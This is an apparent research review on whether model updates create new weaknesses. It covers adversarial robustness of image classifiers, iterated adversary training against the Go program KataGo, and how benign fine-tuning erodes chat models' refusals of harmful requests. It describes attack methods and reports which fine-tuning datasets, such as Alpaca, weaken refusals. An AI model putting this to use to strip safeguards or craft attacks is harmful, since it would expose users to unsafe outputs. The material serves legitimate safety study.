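Robust accuracy can rise even as some safe images become vulnerable, and the totals don't show how many. Suppose an update raises robust accuracy on 10,000 images from 50% to 52% by making 500 images safe and 300 vulnerable. The rise would be the same if the update made 200 images safe and none vulnerable, or 5,000 safe and 4,800 vulnerable.

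Researchers first noticed this problem with ordinary errors. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of examples that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates with the same net change in accuracy, where one creates new errors on 10% of samples and the other on 30%. In a malware detector, each such error could let through a virus that the old model caught.

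Counting images this way misses some new adversarial examples. For one of the 4,500 images that are vulnerable in both versions, brightening a pixel might fool version one, while only darkening it fools version two. The table would not show this change.

Imperfect attacks cause the opposite error, making old vulnerabilities look new. Suppose the two versions are identical, 5,000 images are vulnerable, and each round of attacks misses 2% of them at random. The attack on version one misses 100 images, and the attack on version two succeeds on about 98 of those, so about 98 images appear newly vulnerable even though nothing has changed. Running both versions on each successful adversarial input shows whether that input is new, but it doesn't rule out another weak point in version one near the same image.

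### Updating a robust image classifier

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, applied the idea of negative flips to attacks. They took seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench and numbered them from least to most robust. They then attacked each one on 2,000 test images, using 50 steps of improved PGD on the logit ratio with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Replacing a classifier with a more robust one still made between 2% and 6% of the images newly vulnerable. The number of newly safe images follows from their figures:

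| Replacement | Robust accuracy | Newly vulnerable images | Newly safe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 by model 5 | 58.5% to 59.4% | 126 | 144 |
| Model 6 by model 7 | 60.6% to 63.3% | 80 | 135 |
| Model 1 by model 7 | 55.9% to 63.3% | 65 | 214 |

In the first replacement, the net gain was less than one point, but results changed on 270 images. Missed attacks could explain some of these changes, but a miss rate of 2% would produce only about 16 false cases. The larger problem is that different groups trained these models separately, with different designs and methods. The figures therefore show that exchanges can be large, but not that continued training causes them.

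A second experiment by Angioni and colleagues comes closer to the conjecture. They started from the newer model in each of ten replacements and trained it for 12 more epochs in one of three ways. All three included a penalty for moving away from the old model's logits where the old model was right. The table gives the average change compared with using the newer model as it was:

| Further training | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Images newly vulnerable compared with the old model |
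|---|---|---|---|
| On clean images | −4.6 points | +15.1 points | +11.1 points |
| On attacked images | −2.6 points | +4.4 points | +2.2 points |
| On attacked images, with an added constraint | −1.6 points | +0.3 points | −0.2 points |

Training on clean images produced almost exactly the trade-off that Ray described, with about three images losing robustness for every ordinary error removed. In the worst case, ordinary error fell from 12.9% to 5.4%, while error under attack rose from 40.7% to 84.1%. Because that rise is a net change, at least 43% of the test images must have gone from robust to vulnerable.

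The damage depended heavily on the starting model, though. Training on clean images raised error under attack by 15 to 43 points in the four runs that started from model 5, but by only 4 to 6 points in the four that started from model 7. All the starting models had been trained to resist attacks, and the further training included none. The result is good evidence that an update without adversarial training can undo the effects of earlier adversarial training. It is much weaker evidence that training adds adversarial errors in general, because in the last row ordinary error fell with almost no loss of robustness.

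The constraint in that row is part of a method called robustness-congruent adversarial training. If $f$ gives the logits of the network in training and $x'_i$ is an attacked copy of image $x_i$, the objective is

$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{\|x'_i - x_i\| \le \varepsilon} \Big[\gamma\,\text{loss}(x'_i, y_i) + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|f(x'_i)-f_{\text{start}}(x'_i)\|_2^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{old}}(x'_i)\,\|f(x'_i)-f_{\text{old}}(x'_i)\|_2^2\Big],$$

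with $\alpha+\beta+\gamma=1$. The middle term keeps the network close to the newer model it started from. In the last term, $\mathbf{1}_{\text{old}}$ is 1 if the old model classifies the attacked image correctly and 0 otherwise, so the network copies the old model only where the old model withstands the attack.

This protected overall robustness but barely reduced the number of newly vulnerable images. The average reduction was 0.18 points, or fewer than four images out of 2,000, and the number rose in three of the ten updates. One difficulty is that the last two terms conflict on the images that matter most here, those where the old model resists an attack that fools the newer one.

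Angioni and colleagues also prove that limiting the loss on examples the old model got right needn't slow learning. With $n$ training examples, the gap between the trained model and the best model that meets the limit still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The proof assumes that the old model is independent of the training data, which is false when both models were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. It also doesn't show that a model can be accurate while meeting a strict limit.

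### Learning to resist a second kind of attack

Ray's argument about adversarial training holds only if robustness to one attack doesn't carry over to others. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, likewise describes the trade-offs between robustness to different attacks as apparently fundamental. If they are, each round of adversarial training could create as many weaknesses as it fixes.

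In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained each image classifier against one attack for 100 epochs. They then fine-tuned it for ten more when a new attack appeared, such as one that slightly distorts the shapes in an image. A network that had learned to resist L2 attacks lost some of that resistance when they fine-tuned it only on the distortions.

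They reduced the loss by penalising the largest change that an attack can make to an image's logits. The penalty comes from a theorem: for a suitably bounded and smooth loss, the difference between the average losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the average of

$$\max_{x' \in C_1(x)} \|f(x')-f(x)\|_2 \;+\; \max_{x' \in C_2(x)} \|f(x')-f(x)\|_2,$$

plus a sampling error. Here $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ are the sets of inputs that each attack can reach from $x$. A network could lower this bound by shrinking all its logits, which would leave every adversarial example in place, so the measured accuracy is better evidence than the theorem. The penalty raised the share of images that survived every attack in a sequence of three by about 5.5 points. Losing old protection while gaining new protection is therefore a real effect, but at least part of it comes from how people train and is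 avoidable.

### Repeated attack and retraining

If training mostly replaces old weak points with new ones, repeatedly attacking a model and retraining it on the successful attacks should do little to make it more robust. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, did this 100 times with a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Each attack searched for a short phrase, called a trigger, that makes the model misclassify almost any review when added to the start of the review. They then added the triggers to training reviews and retrained the model.

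Accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 49%, while accuracy on unmodified reviews rose from 82% to 84%. The attack tried to make negative reviews look positive, and the evaluation used only negative reviews, so both gains could come from the model becoming more likely to answer "negative" rather than from the steady removal of weak points. Arockiaraj and colleagues also didn't try the later triggers on earlier versions of the model, so the result doesn't show how many of the remaining weak points were new.

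*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. An earlier group had trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It won 97% of games by exploiting KataGo's poor judgement of groups of stones that form a ring, although amateurs could beat the adversary itself. An attack in Go is a way of playing rather than a small change to an input, so there is no perturbation budget.

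Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of defence and attack. In each round, they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary (18% of the total) and partly on games against itself. Then they froze the new version and trained the adversary to beat it.

With a moderate amount of search, each version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The defences worked less well against newly trained adversaries. The table also includes two other defences: the official KataGo project's training on hand-picked ring positions, and a new Go program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. Search is the number of positions the defender examines per move, and 64 positions is enough for superhuman play.

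| Defence | Adversary | Search | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rounds | final adversary from the same series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | uses a different weakness | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | uses rings again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Vision transformer | adapted from the original | 65,536 | 78% |

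The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program. It failed when the defended program searched more, whereas the original adversary had beaten the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds of training did make the program somewhat more robust.

Tseng and colleagues played every adversary in the series against every version, and the later adversaries generally beat the earlier versions too. The final adversary beat every version, even at high search, so most of what it exploited was old by the definition above. If training had replaced old weaknesses with new ones, the later adversaries would have done well against later versions and badly against earlier ones. The defeats therefore don't show that retraining created new weaknesses. Each round of training had closed one variant of the ring weakness and left others open.

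Each adversary in the series started from the previous one, so it could have kept some skill against old versions. But by the end of each round it was no longer training against those versions, which makes this explanation less likely. The vision transformer's results also support the idea of a shared, older weakness, because it lost 2.5% of its games at low search to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

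The adversary that used a different weakness induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. This weakness is the best candidate for a new one, but it would count as new only if the same adversary failed against KataGo from before the defence. Otherwise, the weakness already existed and people discovered it later.

### Ordinary fine-tuning of language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and customers then often fine-tune those models on their own data. If the fine-tuned model answers a harmful request that the original model refused, that is a new failure in much the same sense as above. The request usually isn't an adversarial example, because nobody has altered it to fool the model.

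Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on harmless questions and answers, then tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Both models fulfilled a substantially larger share of the requests after fine-tuning on either of two widely used datasets. Over five epochs, that share kept rising or stayed at its higher level. The size of the effect is hard to measure precisely from a single run, because one model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests after four epochs on the same data, depending only on the random seed.

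Fine-tuning a model on its own answers to the same questions did much less damage. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the new content matters more than the process of fine-tuning. That is plausible, but training a model on its own answers probably also changes the weights less, because the model already gives those answers a high probability. The experiment doesn't show which of these explains the smaller damage.

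In a larger study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) have since shown that the type of data matters. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points. Most of these runs used only 1,600 harmless examples and adjusted a small set of added weights.

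Training on general instructions and answers caused nearly all the damage to refusals. One such dataset, Alpaca, weakened refusals in all 21 fine-tuned versions of the seven main models, typically by 22 points. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, but in one model the mathematics problems raised the rate of harmful answers by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from the same mathematics dataset in two models, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusals had stayed intact in the runs by Cao and colleagues. Different amounts of training or different safety tests could explain the disagreement, so training on a narrow task may still weaken refusals.

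Almost all the failures are new. The original Llama 3.1 8B answered 2 of 288 harmful requests, and the worst version from the runs that trained only a small set of weights answered 170, so at least 168 requests went from refused to answered. Training all the weights did more harm, raising the share of requests answered to as much as 84%.

The fine-tuned models' internal activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each original model's activations to tell the two kinds of request apart, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated the two kinds as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer begins, where refusal tends to be determined, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with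 weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the rest. The probe was less accurate on requests from other sources, but the contrast between the two positions remained. This correlation doesn't show that the smaller separation caused the weaker refusals.

The original model's probe scores, taken before it answered, were at best only slightly better than chance at predicting which requests the fine-tuned version would answer. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals such as a model's confidence and how far its output shifts between versions, and reached a similar conclusion about ordinary mistakes. Developers therefore need to repeat the safety tests after each update.

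These results resemble those from fine-tuning robust image classifiers on clean images. In both cases, the network learned a protective behaviour in earlier training, then lost much of it when trained on new data with few or no examples of that behaviour. Including such examples isn't a complete solution, because continuing to train on attacks can also reduce robustness, an effect called robust overfitting.

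### Long pretraining and fragile weights

Longer pretraining may make a language model easier to damage by later training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on a set of science questions.

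To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed its predictions, and the same was true of fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Performance after a change to the weights therefore improved with pretraining at first, then got worse once the growing sensitivity outweighed the gains. With larger changes, the decline began earlier in pretraining. They didn't see the decline in a model with seven billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may need longer training to appear at that size, or may not appear at all.

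This fragility concerns changes to the weights, and a model can be sensitive to those without being sensitive to adversarial changes to its input, or the reverse. Similarly, a flat minimum doesn't guarantee robustness. The finding would matter for safety if longer pretraining also made models lose more of their refusals during fine-tuning. Researchers could test this by giving checkpoints from one pretraining run, such as Pythia's, the same refusal training and then the same harmless fine-tuning.
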